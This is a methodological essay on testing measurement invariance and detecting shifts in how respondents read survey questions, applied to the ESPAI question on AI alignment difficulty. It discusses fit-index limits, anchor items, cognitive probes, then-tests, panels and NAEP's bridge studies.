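By the usual rule, a level of invariance fails if CFI drops by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. These limits come from simulation studies that Cheung and Rensvold published in 2002 and Chen in 2007. Murray and colleagues used Chen's limits in their study of teachers' reports, together with a third index that measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. They allowed that index to rise by up to 0.030 when they made the loadings equal, but only by up to 0.010 when they made the intercepts equal.

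The limits can mislead. *Psychometric properties of the symptom and nutrition assessment questionnaire* warns that they were developed for continuous answers, and interprets them cautiously for ordered ones. Both indices also describe the whole model, so in a long questionnaire, one question that has changed a lot may hardly affect them. And a small drop in fit means little if the model did not fit well to begin with. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers routinely neglect to test the configural model properly before they build on it.

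The choice of index may also affect the conclusion. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016), a review of published tests, found that studies reporting indices such as CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. This could be because those indices avoid false alarms, or because they are too lenient.

### A case where the averages could not be compared

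Callous-unemotional traits include a lack of guilt and little empathy. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* (Corbelli, Levantini and colleagues, 2024) measured these traits in pupils around Naples who answered the same questionnaire in sixth and eighth grade. The version tested has 11 items, which reflect two latent variables, callousness and uncaring. There were 730 usable sets of answers from sixth grade and 722 from eighth.

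| Model | χ² | *df* | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 164.39 | 86 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Metric | 177.33 | 95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Scalar | 285.61 | 104 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Making the loadings equal barely affected the fit, lowering CFI by only 0.002. Making the intercepts equal as well raised the excess of χ² over *df* from 82 to 182 and lowered CFI by 0.051, five times the usual limit. But RMSEA rose by only about 0.01, so an analyst who relied on it alone might have accepted scalar invariance. RMSEA rose so little because it divides the excess by all 104 degrees of freedom, only nine of which come from making the intercepts equal.

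Corbelli and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't directly compare the pupils' average scores at the two ages. They suggest that 14-year-olds may have met more of the situations that the items describe, and so agree with them more or less readily, without being more or less callous. They still think it reasonable to compare how the traits relate to other problems. For example, the correlation between callousness and outward problems such as hyperactivity and bad conduct rose from 0.29 to 0.37. Strictly speaking, however, metric invariance supports comparing unstandardised associations, and a correlation can also change because the pupils' scores become more spread out.

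The configural model has 86 degrees of freedom, twice the 43 of the model for one wave, so the analysis treated the two waves as separate groups, although the same pupils answered both times. This ignores the similarity between a pupil's two answers to the same item, but it is the right set-up for ESPAI, where most respondents differ from round to round. These methods don't require interviewing the same people twice. *Inequality in socio-emotional skills* uses them to test invariance between two birth cohorts.

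Another example shows why the starting model matters. In *User perceptions of individually-tailored health information in digital apps*, Ownby, Davenport and Caballero (2026) asked people with chronic illnesses eight five-option questions about whether an app's advice suited them. They had 275 respondents at first and 240 three months later. Metric invariance held by the usual limits, but scalar invariance failed, with CFI dropping by 0.05. However, the configural model, which is the starting model, already had an RMSEA of 0.11, and many analysts want 0.08 or less. The average answers were all above 4 out of 5, and Ownby and colleagues think this crowding at the top of the scale probably contributed to the failure.

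### What to do after a failure

When invariance fails, analysts most often look for the questions responsible. Under *partial invariance*, they let some loadings or thresholds differ between rounds and keep the rest equal. The questions whose loadings and thresholds stay equal are the *anchor items*, which put the rounds on a common scale. A long-standing recommendation is that two anchors are enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, while a detailed simulation from 2019 found that partial invariance worked well under various conditions.

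The answers alone don't determine which questions should be the anchors. Suppose that four questions have equal loadings and that the average leaning rises by 0.2 on the first three and by 0.7 on the fourth. The answers fit equally well if *h* rose by 0.2 and the fourth question changed by 0.5, or if *h* rose by 0.7 and the other three each changed by −0.5. Analysts prefer the first explanation because it requires fewer questions to have changed. This preference leads to the wrong anchors if the first three questions mention "alignment" and the word has changed its meaning, while the fourth describes the problem in plain language. It is better to choose anchors using evidence about how people read the questions than by the fit of the model.

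To examine questions one at a time, an analyst can add the survey round directly to the equation for a question's leaning:

$$y^* = a + b\,h + \beta x + e$$

Here *x* is 0 for 2016 and 1 for 2023. If *β* isn't zero, people with the same judgement answer this question differently in the two years. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this approach needs smaller samples than fitting a separate model to each round. Its basic form assumes equal loadings, but adding an interaction between *h* and *x* allows the loading to change too.

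A simpler alternative is *ordinal regression*, which doesn't require a factor model. The analyst predicts the answer to one question from the respondent's total score on the anchor items and the survey round:

$$\log\frac{P(y > c)}{P(y \le c)} = -k_c + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 s x$$

The score *s* stands in for *h*, and *k*_c is the cut-off for option *c*. If *β*₂ is above zero and *β*₃ is zero, respondents in 2023 chose higher answers than respondents in 2016 with the same score. If *β*₃ isn't zero, the size of the difference depends on the score. The score contains error, especially when it comes from only two or three questions, so people with the same *s* may not have quite the same *h*. An analyst who tests every question separately should correct for the number of tests, or chance alone will make some questions seem to have changed.

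Approximate methods don't require exact equality for any question. A Bayesian version assumes that differences in loadings and intercepts are small, for example normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.01, which puts most of them between −0.2 and 0.2. This works well when many small differences cancel out. If one question has changed a lot, the method pulls its estimate towards the others and distorts both.

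Another approximate method, the *alignment method* (unrelated to AI alignment), lets every loading and intercept differ, then chooses the averages and variances of *h* that leave as few questions as possible with large differences. As a rule of thumb, it is reliable when less than 20% of the loadings and intercepts really differ, though it sometimes works when half do. Like the previous method, it assumes that most of the questions still work as before, so it would also choose wrongly in the example with four questions. Both methods are most useful for comparing dozens of countries and less useful for a series with three or four survey rounds.

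### Using the model to detect changed meaning

The same models can help identify what kind of change took place. In *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005), the psychometrician Frans Oort applied them to patients' ratings of their own health. As Leitgöb and colleagues describe his scheme, reconceptualisation appears as a change in which questions reflect which latent variable. A change in the size of a loading indicates *reprioritisation*, which means that one aspect now matters more or less to the overall judgement. A change in an intercept indicates recalibration by the same amount across the scale, while a change in error variance can indicate that people are stretching or shrinking the scale.

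Oort also split the change in the average answer to a question, *ȳ*, into three parts:

$$\Delta \bar{y} = \underbrace{\Delta a}_{\text{recalibration}} + \underbrace{\mu_2\,\Delta b}_{\text{reprioritisation}} + \underbrace{b_1\,\Delta\mu}_{\text{true change}}$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the earlier and later rounds. Suppose that *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, *b* from 0.8 to 0.9, and the average of *h* from 3.0 to 3.2. The average answer then rises by 0.68, from 2.90 to 3.58. Recalibration contributes 0.20 of this rise, reprioritisation 0.32 and true change 0.16. The algebra is related to Kitagawa's method for separating changed judgements from changed readings, but here the analyst doesn't need to know which system each respondent had in mind.

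Leitgöb and colleagues describe an extension to surveys of different people in each round, but it requires a stronger assumption. Its results are unbiased only if the question that sets the scale for *h* is itself invariant. The labels also imply more than the statistics show. For example, an intercept can change because answers crowd at the end of the scale, without any change in people's standards.

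For alignment, the scheme is weakest at detecting reconceptualisation. Suppose all respondents switch from picturing agents to picturing language models, but those who think one part of the problem is hard still tend to think the other parts are hard. The same questions then still reflect one latent variable, so configural invariance holds. Oort's method would attribute a fall in ratings to true change, even though people have started rating a different problem.

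### Do comparisons require invariance at all?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, object to the common practice of treating a failed test as proof that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They argue that a main cause of failure is the limit a bounded scale puts on variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that average *m* can't have a variance above (5 − *m*)(*m* − 1), which is 4 when the average is 3 but only 0.76 when it is 4.8. Where nearly everyone agrees, the answers have little room to vary together, so the associations between them can differ from those in a divided country even if everyone understands the questions the same way.

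This is a fair concern about surveys like Ownby and colleagues', but less so for the ESPAI hardness question, whose average answer rose from about 3.1 in 2016 to 3.6 in 2023. The threshold model also allows for some crowding, because the underlying leaning has no upper limit.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue in their reply, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, that several of the main objections are conceptually and statistically wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what a set of questions measures. In a *reflective* model, the latent variable causes the answers, so the answers should be correlated. In a *formative* model, the answers make up the quantity, as income and education make up an index of social status, and they needn't be correlated. Welzel and colleagues regard the measurement of values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply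 that Welzel and colleagues don't give enough theoretical reason for this, and that they ignore how much harder a formative model makes it to check whether the questions are any good.

The difficulty of alignment could reasonably be treated as reflective or formative. The reflective model is appropriate if researchers have a general sense of how hard the problem is and it affects all their answers. But if "the difficulty of alignment" means the combined difficulty of several separate tasks, a researcher can rate one task easy and another nearly impossible without contradiction. The total is then a formative index, and a factor model that fits badly isn't evidence that anyone misunderstood the questions. Survey designers need to decide which they mean before seeing the results, or they can use the formative view to excuse any failure.

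Some psychometricians go further and deny that valid comparisons need invariance. They argue that when questions have drifted apart, there is no uniquely correct definition of the change in *h*, and the one given by partial invariance is no more correct than those given by the approximate methods. The methods just rely on different questions. Others have pointed out that invariance doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison either, which fits the fact that questions can drift together unnoticed.

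Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, calls invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of groups. In answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, simple country averages were almost indistinguishable from scores based on a factor model with approximate invariance, which suggests that the choice of method sometimes makes little difference. But both sets of scores come from the same answers, so if the questions had all changed in meaning, both would be wrong in the same way.

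Researchers tracking a trend in alignment difficulty should calculate the change under several choices of anchor and report the range. In the example with four questions, the range is 0.2 to 0.7, so judged difficulty rose under every choice. If it had risen under some choices and fallen under others, the survey would not establish even the direction of the change.

### The three ESPAI questions

A one-factor model may not suit ESPAI's three questions about Russell's argument, because importance, value and hardness are not clearly indicators of one quantity. One researcher may think the problem is important but easy. Another may think it is so hard that working on it today is a waste of time, and would therefore rate its hardness high and the value of working on it low. The published trends for the three questions also diverged between 2022 and 2023.

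A factor model couldn't settle the matter, because with three continuous items it fits perfectly by construction. Three items have three variances and three covariances, and the model uses three loadings and three error variances to reproduce these six numbers, so it has no degrees of freedom left. Suppose, with invented figures, that importance correlates 0.5 with value and 0.3 with hardness, and that value correlates 0.2 with hardness. The loading for importance is then

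$$b_{\text{imp}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.2}} \approx 0.87$$

The same calculation gives loadings of 0.58 for value and 0.35 for hardness. Multiplying any two loadings gives the correlation between their items. The fit is perfect, but only 12% of the variance in hardness (0.35²) comes from the latent variable. That variable is better described as how seriously people take Russell's argument than as the difficulty of alignment.

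An analyst could still test whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across rounds, since those requirements add degrees of freedom. The ordered version of the model can also fail to fit the data, because it has to predict how often each of the 125 possible combinations of answers occurs. But passing these tests would not show that the latent variable is difficulty. The tests also require individual answers. The most useful test would need those from 2016 as well as the published ones from 2022 and 2023, because the hardness ratings rose between the first two rounds.

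### A set of questions that could be tested

Four items are the minimum for testing a one-factor model within a single round, and five leave some room for failures. The survey could first describe one system, such as an AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task and works for months without supervision. It could then ask, with the same five options each time, how hard it would be to:

- specify what the system should aim for
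- make it keep that aim in situations unlike its training
- detect whether it behaves well only when people are watching
- judge work that its overseers cannot check themselves
- prevent it from resisting correction or shutdown.

With five items, a one-factor model estimates ten parameters from 15 variances and covariances, leaving five degrees of freedom in each round. If two items later changed, three would remain as possible anchors. If the model failed in the first round, the organisers would know to report five separate trends instead of one. They should also include a rating of an unrelated problem whose difficulty doesn't change, because the factor model can't detect a general shift towards "harder" by itself.

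Tse and colleagues treat groups of 100, 200 and 500 as small, medium and large. The 95% margin of error on a change in the average of *h* is at least 0.20 standard deviations with 200 respondents per round, and at least 0.12 with 500. Either sample size would be enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the ESPAI hardness answers. Rarely used options are a bigger problem. Only 3% of respondents answered "much easier" in 2023, which would be six people out of 200, so a threshold estimated from their answers would be very uncertain. About 500 respondents per round would therefore be a sensible target, though analysts might still have to merge the two lowest options.

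ESPAI had 2,778 responses in 2023, so it could reach this target by giving the block to a random fifth of its respondents. Each of them would have to receive all five items. If the organisers gave different items to different people, they would get accurate percentages for each item but not the correlations between items, which are needed to fit a factor model.

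## How to find out what respondents understood by the question

Statistics cannot show whether a single question's meaning has changed, so a researcher who has only the ESPAI hardness item needs to ask respondents how they understood it. The best time to ask is while they are answering or straight afterwards. Researchers can also ask years later, but respondents may not remember accurately by then.

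### Think-aloud interviews and written probes

In a *think-aloud interview*, a respondent takes the survey with an interviewer present and says whatever comes to mind while reading and answering. For example, a respondent might read Russell's passage and say "so, like a chatbot that flatters you", which reveals an interpretation that their ticked box would not show. Interviewers usually add *probes*, follow-up questions about how the respondent understood the item and arrived at an answer. Survey methodologists call the whole approach *cognitive interviewing*.

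Interviews can uncover readings that nobody expected, but they are a poor way to measure how common those readings are. Suppose one respondent in ten pictures a recommender system. The chance that at least one of 15 interviewees does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, and with 30 interviewees it is 96%. But if three of the 30 mention recommender systems, the true share could be between about 2% and 27%.

Written probes in the survey itself can reach hundreds of people. With 200 answers in each of two rounds, the margin of error on a change in the share of respondents who pictured a given AI system is at most about 10 percentage points. But nobody can ask respondents what a vague answer meant. In 1966, the sociologist Howard Schuman proposed limiting the burden on respondents with the "random probe", in which interviewers follow up on only a random selection of the closed questions.

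A probe should come after the rating, on a new page that doesn't let respondents go back. Otherwise, thinking about particular systems could change their ratings and make them no longer comparable with those from earlier surveys. The probe may still affect answers to later questions, so the survey team should give it to a random subset of respondents and compare their later answers with everyone else's.

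### A probe script for the hardness question

These questions could follow the hardness item:

1. When you rated how hard this problem is, what kind of AI system did you have in mind, if any?
2. What did you imagine going wrong?
3. Did you picture a system that exists today, one that might exist within ten years, one further off, or no particular time?
4. Which other problems in AI did you compare it with?
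5. What would researchers have to achieve for you to consider this problem solved?

The first probe needs the words "if any" because some people rate the problem without picturing any system, and may invent one if the question assumes they pictured one. The fourth probe is about the comparison class, which can change even when the referent doesn't. The fifth should help distinguish people who want fewer bad answers from a chatbot from people who want a guarantee about a superhuman agent.

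An interviewer can also ask respondents to explain "this problem" in their own words and to say why they chose "harder" rather than "much harder". In a written survey, the first two probes are the most useful. Faced with five open questions in a row, many people would probably skip them or write only a word or two.

### Coding the answers

To compare rounds, coders need to sort the written answers into categories. A simple scheme for the hardness question could be:

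| Dimension | Codes |
|---|---|
| System | Existing language model; other existing system; future system far more capable than today's; any system that optimises an objective; none or unclear |
| Failure | False, offensive or unhelpful output; harmful side effects of a badly chosen objective; seeking power or resisting control; misuse by people; none or unclear |
| Time horizon | Present; within ten years; later; none or unclear |

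The answer "any system that optimises an objective" needs its own code because Russell's passage describes the problem in those terms, and a respondent who gives it may just have followed the text.

An answer can fit several codes. For the 2016 round, AI Impacts sorted 74 researchers' descriptions of the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI. The category counts add up to 102, so some answers must have received more than one code. People's views can also shift as they talk. In *analyze transcripts*, a summary of coded interviews with AI researchers, the percentages for expected timelines to artificial general intelligence add up to 118% because several people endorsed more than one timeline during their interviews. For the hardness question, coders could record every failure a respondent mentions but choose one main system per respondent, so that the shares of respondents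 picturing each system add up to 100%.

Two people should code a trial batch independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and then code a fresh batch. They should calculate Cohen's kappa from the fresh batch before any further discussion, separately for each dimension and year.

Even fairly good coders will distort a trend. Suppose they correctly label 90% of the answers about language models, but also give that label to 10% of the other answers. If the true share of answers about language models rises from 20% to 60%, the labelled share rises from 26% to 58%, which is 32 points instead of 40. Error rates that stay the same over the years therefore make a change look smaller, and if they differ between years, they can make a change appear where there was none.

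Coding may well differ between years because the coders' vocabulary changes. In 2016, a respondent who wrote "an agent" probably meant a system that acts to achieve a goal. A coder in 2026 may take it to mean a language model that uses tools. Hiding the date from coders keeps them from seeing the trend they expect, but it also removes a clue to what the word meant. One solution is to code everything with the dates hidden, then recode the answers that contain words known to be ambiguous, this time with the dates visible, and report both results.

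Computers could do some of this work. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses answers from over 4,000 researchers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Its team tried automated methods but found that repeated rounds of hand coding captured the range of issues better. Language models may do better now, and a team can test this by comparing a model's codes with those of two people on the same sample.

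### What the ESPAI team tested

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the 2016 team developed its questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, which AI Impacts says took several rounds. The hardness question was not new, and there is no sign that these interviews covered it. The AI Impacts methodology FAQ also describes test-takers saying aloud what they thought the questions meant, but it doesn't give dates or say which questions this helped to improve. None of these accounts describes how people interpreted Russell's passage.

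Question testing suggested a possible explanation for the large gap between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations". Grace and colleagues think that respondents may have included physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the technology, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". If people can overlook such a direct instruction, some may also overlook the words "highly advanced AI" above Russell's passage.

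The 2016 questionnaire asked for the probability of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022) explains that, in retrospect, it seemed unclear how bad the outcome had to be, so she added two questions specifically about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2022, the median answers to the new questions were 5% and 10%, compared with 5% for the old one. This is some evidence that the old answers weren't mostly about milder disasters, but AI Impacts' FAQ still lists uncertainty about which outcomes respondents imagine as a weakness of the survey.

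Even good testing in 2016 couldn't show how people read the hardness question in 2023. If all 15 interviewees in 2016 had pictured a superhuman agent, that would be good evidence that the wording worked as intended at the time, but none of them had used a modern chatbot. To learn whether people's reading of the question had changed, the designers would need to repeat the interviews in every round, with the same script and similar people, and keep the transcripts. Most teams test questions only to find confusing wording before a survey goes out, so they have little reason to retest an old one.

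ESPAI may already have some evidence about how respondents' interpretations changed. The AI Impacts questionnaires for 2016 and 2022 both have two optional boxes for written answers after the hardness item. One is for answers to "Do you have any comments on your interpretation of this question?" and the other is for the considerations that were important. The 2016 printout restricts the considerations box to a random tenth of respondents. It shows no such restriction on the interpretation box, although it leaves out part of the randomisation.

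There may be few answers, since a tenth of the 352 respondents in 2016 is about 35 people. When the survey asked about misunderstandings, 74 of the 118 people who answered also wrote something in the optional box. At that rate, the considerations box would have produced about 22 answers at most. The questions are also vaguer than the probes above, so many people will not have mentioned a particular system. Still, these comments are probably the only direct record of how respondents read the hardness question in 2016, and coding them alongside those from later rounds would take little work.

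### What probes have found elsewhere

Researchers seem to have used probes much more often to compare countries than to compare years, but the same reasoning applies to both. In 2013, Michael Braun, Dorothée Behr and Lars Kaczmirek reported a web survey in six countries that asked standard questions about attitudes to immigrants and also asked what type of immigrants respondents had been thinking of. The groups people named largely reflected immigration to their own country, so respondents in Germany and the United States were answering about different groups.

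Behr and colleagues used the same design for a question about the right to civil disobedience. They asked respondents what they associated with the term, and mainly those in the United States and Canada mentioned violence and destruction. A respondent who pictures a riot may well give a lower rating than one who pictures a sit-in, even if both approve of sit-ins and condemn riots.

What people picture can also be related to the answer they give. In 2010, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked British respondents who they had thought of when answering whether most people can be trusted. Those who had thought of people they knew were much more likely to say yes than those who had thought of strangers. If the share thinking of people they knew grew over the years, measured trust could rise without anyone becoming more trusting.

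### Re-rating the past

Some health researchers use a *then-test* to deal with changing standards. After treatment, patients rate their current health, and then rate their health before treatment by their present standard. The man with back pain rated it 5 before he had renal colic and 3 afterwards. If he now says that the original pain was also a 3, the then-test correctly shows no improvement.

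Write *pre* for the original rating, *post* for the present one and *then* for the new rating of the past. The observed change splits into two parts:

$$\text{post} - \text{pre} = \underbrace{(\text{post} - \text{then})}_{\text{change in the thing rated}} + \underbrace{(\text{then} - \text{pre})}_{\text{change in standard}}$$

For the man with back pain, this gives −2 = 0 + (−2).

The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues made an influential case for this method in 1979. They had evaluated a course meant to make US Air Force personnel less dogmatic, and ordinary before-and-after ratings suggested that it had made them more dogmatic. Participants said in interviews that when they filled in the first questionnaire, they hadn't realised how dogmatic they were. In later studies by Howard's group, changes measured by having participants re-rate their past selves agreed better with outside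 assessments of behaviour than ordinary before-and-after differences did.

The case against the then-test is that people don't remember their past states well. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterward, the students who had taken the course remembered rating their original skills lower than they had, which made it look as though they had improved, but their grades were no better than those of the students on the waiting list.

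Memory can also hide a change in opinion. Gregory Markus compared the positions Americans took on political issues in 1973 with what they remembered of those positions in 1982. Their memories were closer to their 1982 opinions than to what they had said in 1973. People may reconstruct the past from their present view and their beliefs about how much they have changed, which would explain both results. Students expect a course to help, whereas people tend to think their political opinions are stable.

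The then-test also may not achieve its main purpose, which is to get two ratings made by the same standard. Sandra Nolte and colleagues tested this in 2009 with people who had attended courses on managing chronic disease. In their study the then-test made the comparison worse, since more questions failed invariance tests when the researchers compared then-test ratings with ratings after the course than when they compared the ordinary ratings from before and after.

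A version for alignment could be, "By today's understanding, how hard was this problem in 2016?" Unlike a patient re-rating their own earlier health, a researcher answering this question may have learned a great deal about the problem since then. If she discovers in 2020 that alignment is harder than she thought, she will say that it was already hard in 2016, and the formula above would count her change of opinion as a change in standard.

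It would be better to ask the respondent about her earlier belief as well: "Think back to how hard you believed this problem was in 2016. How would you describe that belief, using the answer options as you use them now?" Suppose she ticked 3 in 2016 and ticks 5 today. She now rates the problem as it was in 2016 a 5, so she doesn't think it has become harder, and she rates her belief at the time a 4. If her memory is accurate, one point of the two-point rise comes from a change in how she uses the answer options and the other from a change of mind.

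Both questions should repeat Russell's passage and ask the respondent to compare the problem with other AI problems as they were in 2016. Even then, her answers can't distinguish a change in how she uses the scale from a change in what she thinks the problem is, because she may now remember worrying about chatbots when she never did.

The direction of the memory bias is hard to predict. A researcher who believes the whole field has become more worried may remember being more relaxed in 2016 than she was, while one who is proud of having seen the danger early may remember being more worried than she was. Many others can't answer at all, because Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so at least half were not yet working in it in 2016.

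The then-test is therefore too weak to correct the published trend. It would be more useful as a supplementary question for people whose 2016 answers are on record. The survey team could also ask these people which box they ticked in 2016 and check their replies against the record, which would give some idea of how reliable their memories are.

### Asking the same people again

A *panel* is a group of people who answer the same survey more than once. Using a panel rules out a change of sample, but members may still come to understand the question differently, because they live through the same changes in vocabulary and technology as everyone else.

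The 2019 follow-up to ESPAI shows that a panel and a fresh sample can give different results. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the team recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, of whom 84 replied. The team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers and use both sets. The panel's forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 14 years later than it had been in 2016, while the fresh 2019 sample's forecast was only two years later than the full 2016 sample's (2060 instead of 2058). With 49 people, the panel's shift was not statistically significant, so it might have been chance.

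The panel also got the original 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence, whereas the fresh sample got a new one. This makes the panel's answers easier to compare over time. Changed definitions also make other results from the 2019 survey harder to compare with those from 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in 2016, but warns that the two surveys defined safety differently, which may explain the rise. The 2022 ESPAI round used the original definition and found 69%. This suggests that opinion really had changed by 2022, but it doesn't show how much of the change had happened by 2019.

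People who stay in a panel may differ from those who drop out. Of those who didn't reply in 2019, 29% had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who replied. Researchers who studied in Asia have tended to forecast earlier dates. This difference can't explain why the same 49 people changed their forecasts, but it is a reason not to treat them as typical of the field.

In 2022, AI Impacts set up a larger matched panel. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had received before, instead of a new random selection. These respondents also got some extra questions from the 2019 survey. AI Impacts' results page describes this design but gives no results for the panel, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

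Those results could be very informative because they cover the years in which the average hardness answer rose by about half a step. If 49 people had answered the hardness question in both years, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on their average change would be about 0.3, which is small enough to detect a half-step rise. If panel members' answers had barely changed, that would suggest most of the published rise came from new respondents.

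The newcomers might answer differently because they hold a different opinion or because they have a different problem in mind. Probes in both rounds would help to show which. Without probes from 2016, researchers can still use a panel to compare returning and new respondents in 2022. If both groups picture the same kinds of system but newcomers rate the problem as harder, a difference in opinion is the more likely explanation.

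Murray and colleagues point out that people may answer a questionnaire differently simply because they have filled it in before, as with practice effects on cognitive tests. They also describe a study of a depression questionnaire in which patients scored some items higher after therapy than equally depressed people had before it, perhaps because therapy had made them more aware of their symptoms. Similarly, a researcher who first met Russell's argument in the 2016 survey may have thought about it since. Repeat respondents could be compared with a fresh sample from the same 2015 conference authors, who would have spent as long in the field without having taken the survey.

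### Reporting difficulty within each reading

Once coders have classified the answers to the probes, the survey team should publish the hardness ratings separately for each reading, along with the share of respondents who gave it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| System in mind | Share, round 1 | "Harder" or "much harder", round 1 | Share, round 2 | "Harder" or "much harder", round 2 |
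|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing language model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Future, far more capable system | 60% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| None or unclear | 20% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 56% | 100% | 54% |

The share answering "harder" or "much harder" rose by ten points in every group but fell by two points overall, because more people pictured language models. Anyone with the full table can apply Kitagawa's method.

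The team should keep the "none or unclear" row in the table. Without it, a change in how many people wrote a clear answer could look like a change in what they pictured. The team should also publish the number of people in each row, because percentages from small groups are very uncertain. If 200 answers are coded and 10% of respondents share a reading, that row contains only 20 people, and the margin of error on their hardness rating could be as large as 22 percentage points.

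## How to keep the old questions and add new ones

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In 1986 its reading scores fell so steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds that the officials in charge didn't believe them. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in other subjects. NAEP's director said that if the drop were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem", but test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall.

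### The reading scores of 1986

There were many possible explanations, including that some students had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate from the existing data how much the changes to the test had affected the results.

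A panel of experts appointed by the Education Department blamed those changes. It noted that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*). It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought instead that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have hurt weaker readers.

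To check whether the change in the test had affected scores, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions to students in 1988. If random groups take different versions in the same year, their reading ability should be about equal, so any difference in scores beyond sampling error must come from the versions.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading ability had dipped only slightly in 1986 and recovered by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The rest of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They never traced it to a single change and described the results as "not fully understood". But they drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use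 new questions for long-range trends only after asking them in two consecutive assessments.

The 1986 students had answered many of the same questions as the 1984 students, so keeping the wording of a question is not enough. This matters for ESPAI, whose organisers kept Russell's passage but changed the order and flow of the 2023 survey.

### What can go wrong when nothing changes

After 1986, NAEP split its programme into a main assessment that could change with the curriculum and a long-term trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, explains why even keeping the same booklets and procedures is risky, using an example from Rebecca Zwick, who had helped investigate the 1986 scores. NAEP asked the same science question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and it became easier over time, probably because acid rain was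 in the news rather than because students had become better at science.

The ESPAI hardness item could age in a similar way. Researchers who first met Russell's argument in the 2016 survey had to work out what he meant. A researcher who has heard it many times may skim the passage, recognise it as being about alignment, and rate the difficulty of whatever she now associates with alignment.

An old test can also miss progress on things it barely covers. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) compares NAEP's two mathematics series. About 70% of the eighth-grade questions in the long-term series required only simple recall, compared with 42% in the main assessment. When analysts set the two series equal in 1990, later gains were larger on the main assessment, the more demanding test. Shepard argues that nobody could have detected those gains from the old test alone. In reading,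 however, the two series showed no significant difference, although their questions differed in much the same way.

In *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, Ho (2022) proposes replacing old questions gradually and judging comparability over a moving window of four to eight years. He compares this to a consumer price index, which eventually replaces rotary phones with mobile phones because the price of a rotary phone today would not help measure inflation.

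This makes sense for a school test with hundreds of questions and frequent rounds. ESPAI has one hardness question, and if its organisers replaced it, they would lose the comparison people care about most, which goes back to 2016. They can instead keep the question word for word in later surveys, as a *legacy item*, and add new items next to it.

### Running a bridge wave

A *bridge wave* is a survey round that asks both old and new items to link the two series. The simplest design randomly gives each respondent either the old item or the new one. Alternatively, everyone answers both in random order, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people but lets one answer influence the other. NAEP combines the two approaches. In the bridge studies Shepard describes, one random group takes the old test, another takes the new test and a third takes a mixture.

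Let *O*₁ be the average answer to the old item in the original round, *O*_b and *N*_b the averages for the old and new items in the bridge wave, and *N*₂ the average for the new item in a later round. The gap between the items is *G* = *N*_b − *O*_b, and the estimated change since the original round is

$$T = (N_2 - G) - O_1 = (N_2 - N_b) + (O_b - O_1)$$

Suppose the old item averaged 3.1 in 2016. In a bridge wave that asks both items, the old item averages 3.6 and the new one 3.9, a gap of 0.3. If the new item averages 4.0 two years later, that corresponds to 3.7 on the old item, a rise of 0.6 since 2016.

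The estimate now depends on four averages instead of two, and each has its own sampling error. With 474 people behind every average and a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error of each is about 0.05. A direct comparison of two rounds has a 95% margin of error of 0.14, but the linked comparison has a margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{4} \times \frac{1.1}{\sqrt{474}} \approx 0.20$$

An analyst who treats the gap of 0.3 as exact will report too narrow a margin. A second bridge, to another item, would widen the margin to 0.24.

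A bridge can't correct for earlier changes in how people read the old item. The formula's term *O*_b − *O*₁ compares answers to that item across the years before the bridge, so if people came to read it differently between 2016 and 2022, a bridge wave in 2027 would carry that error into the new series.

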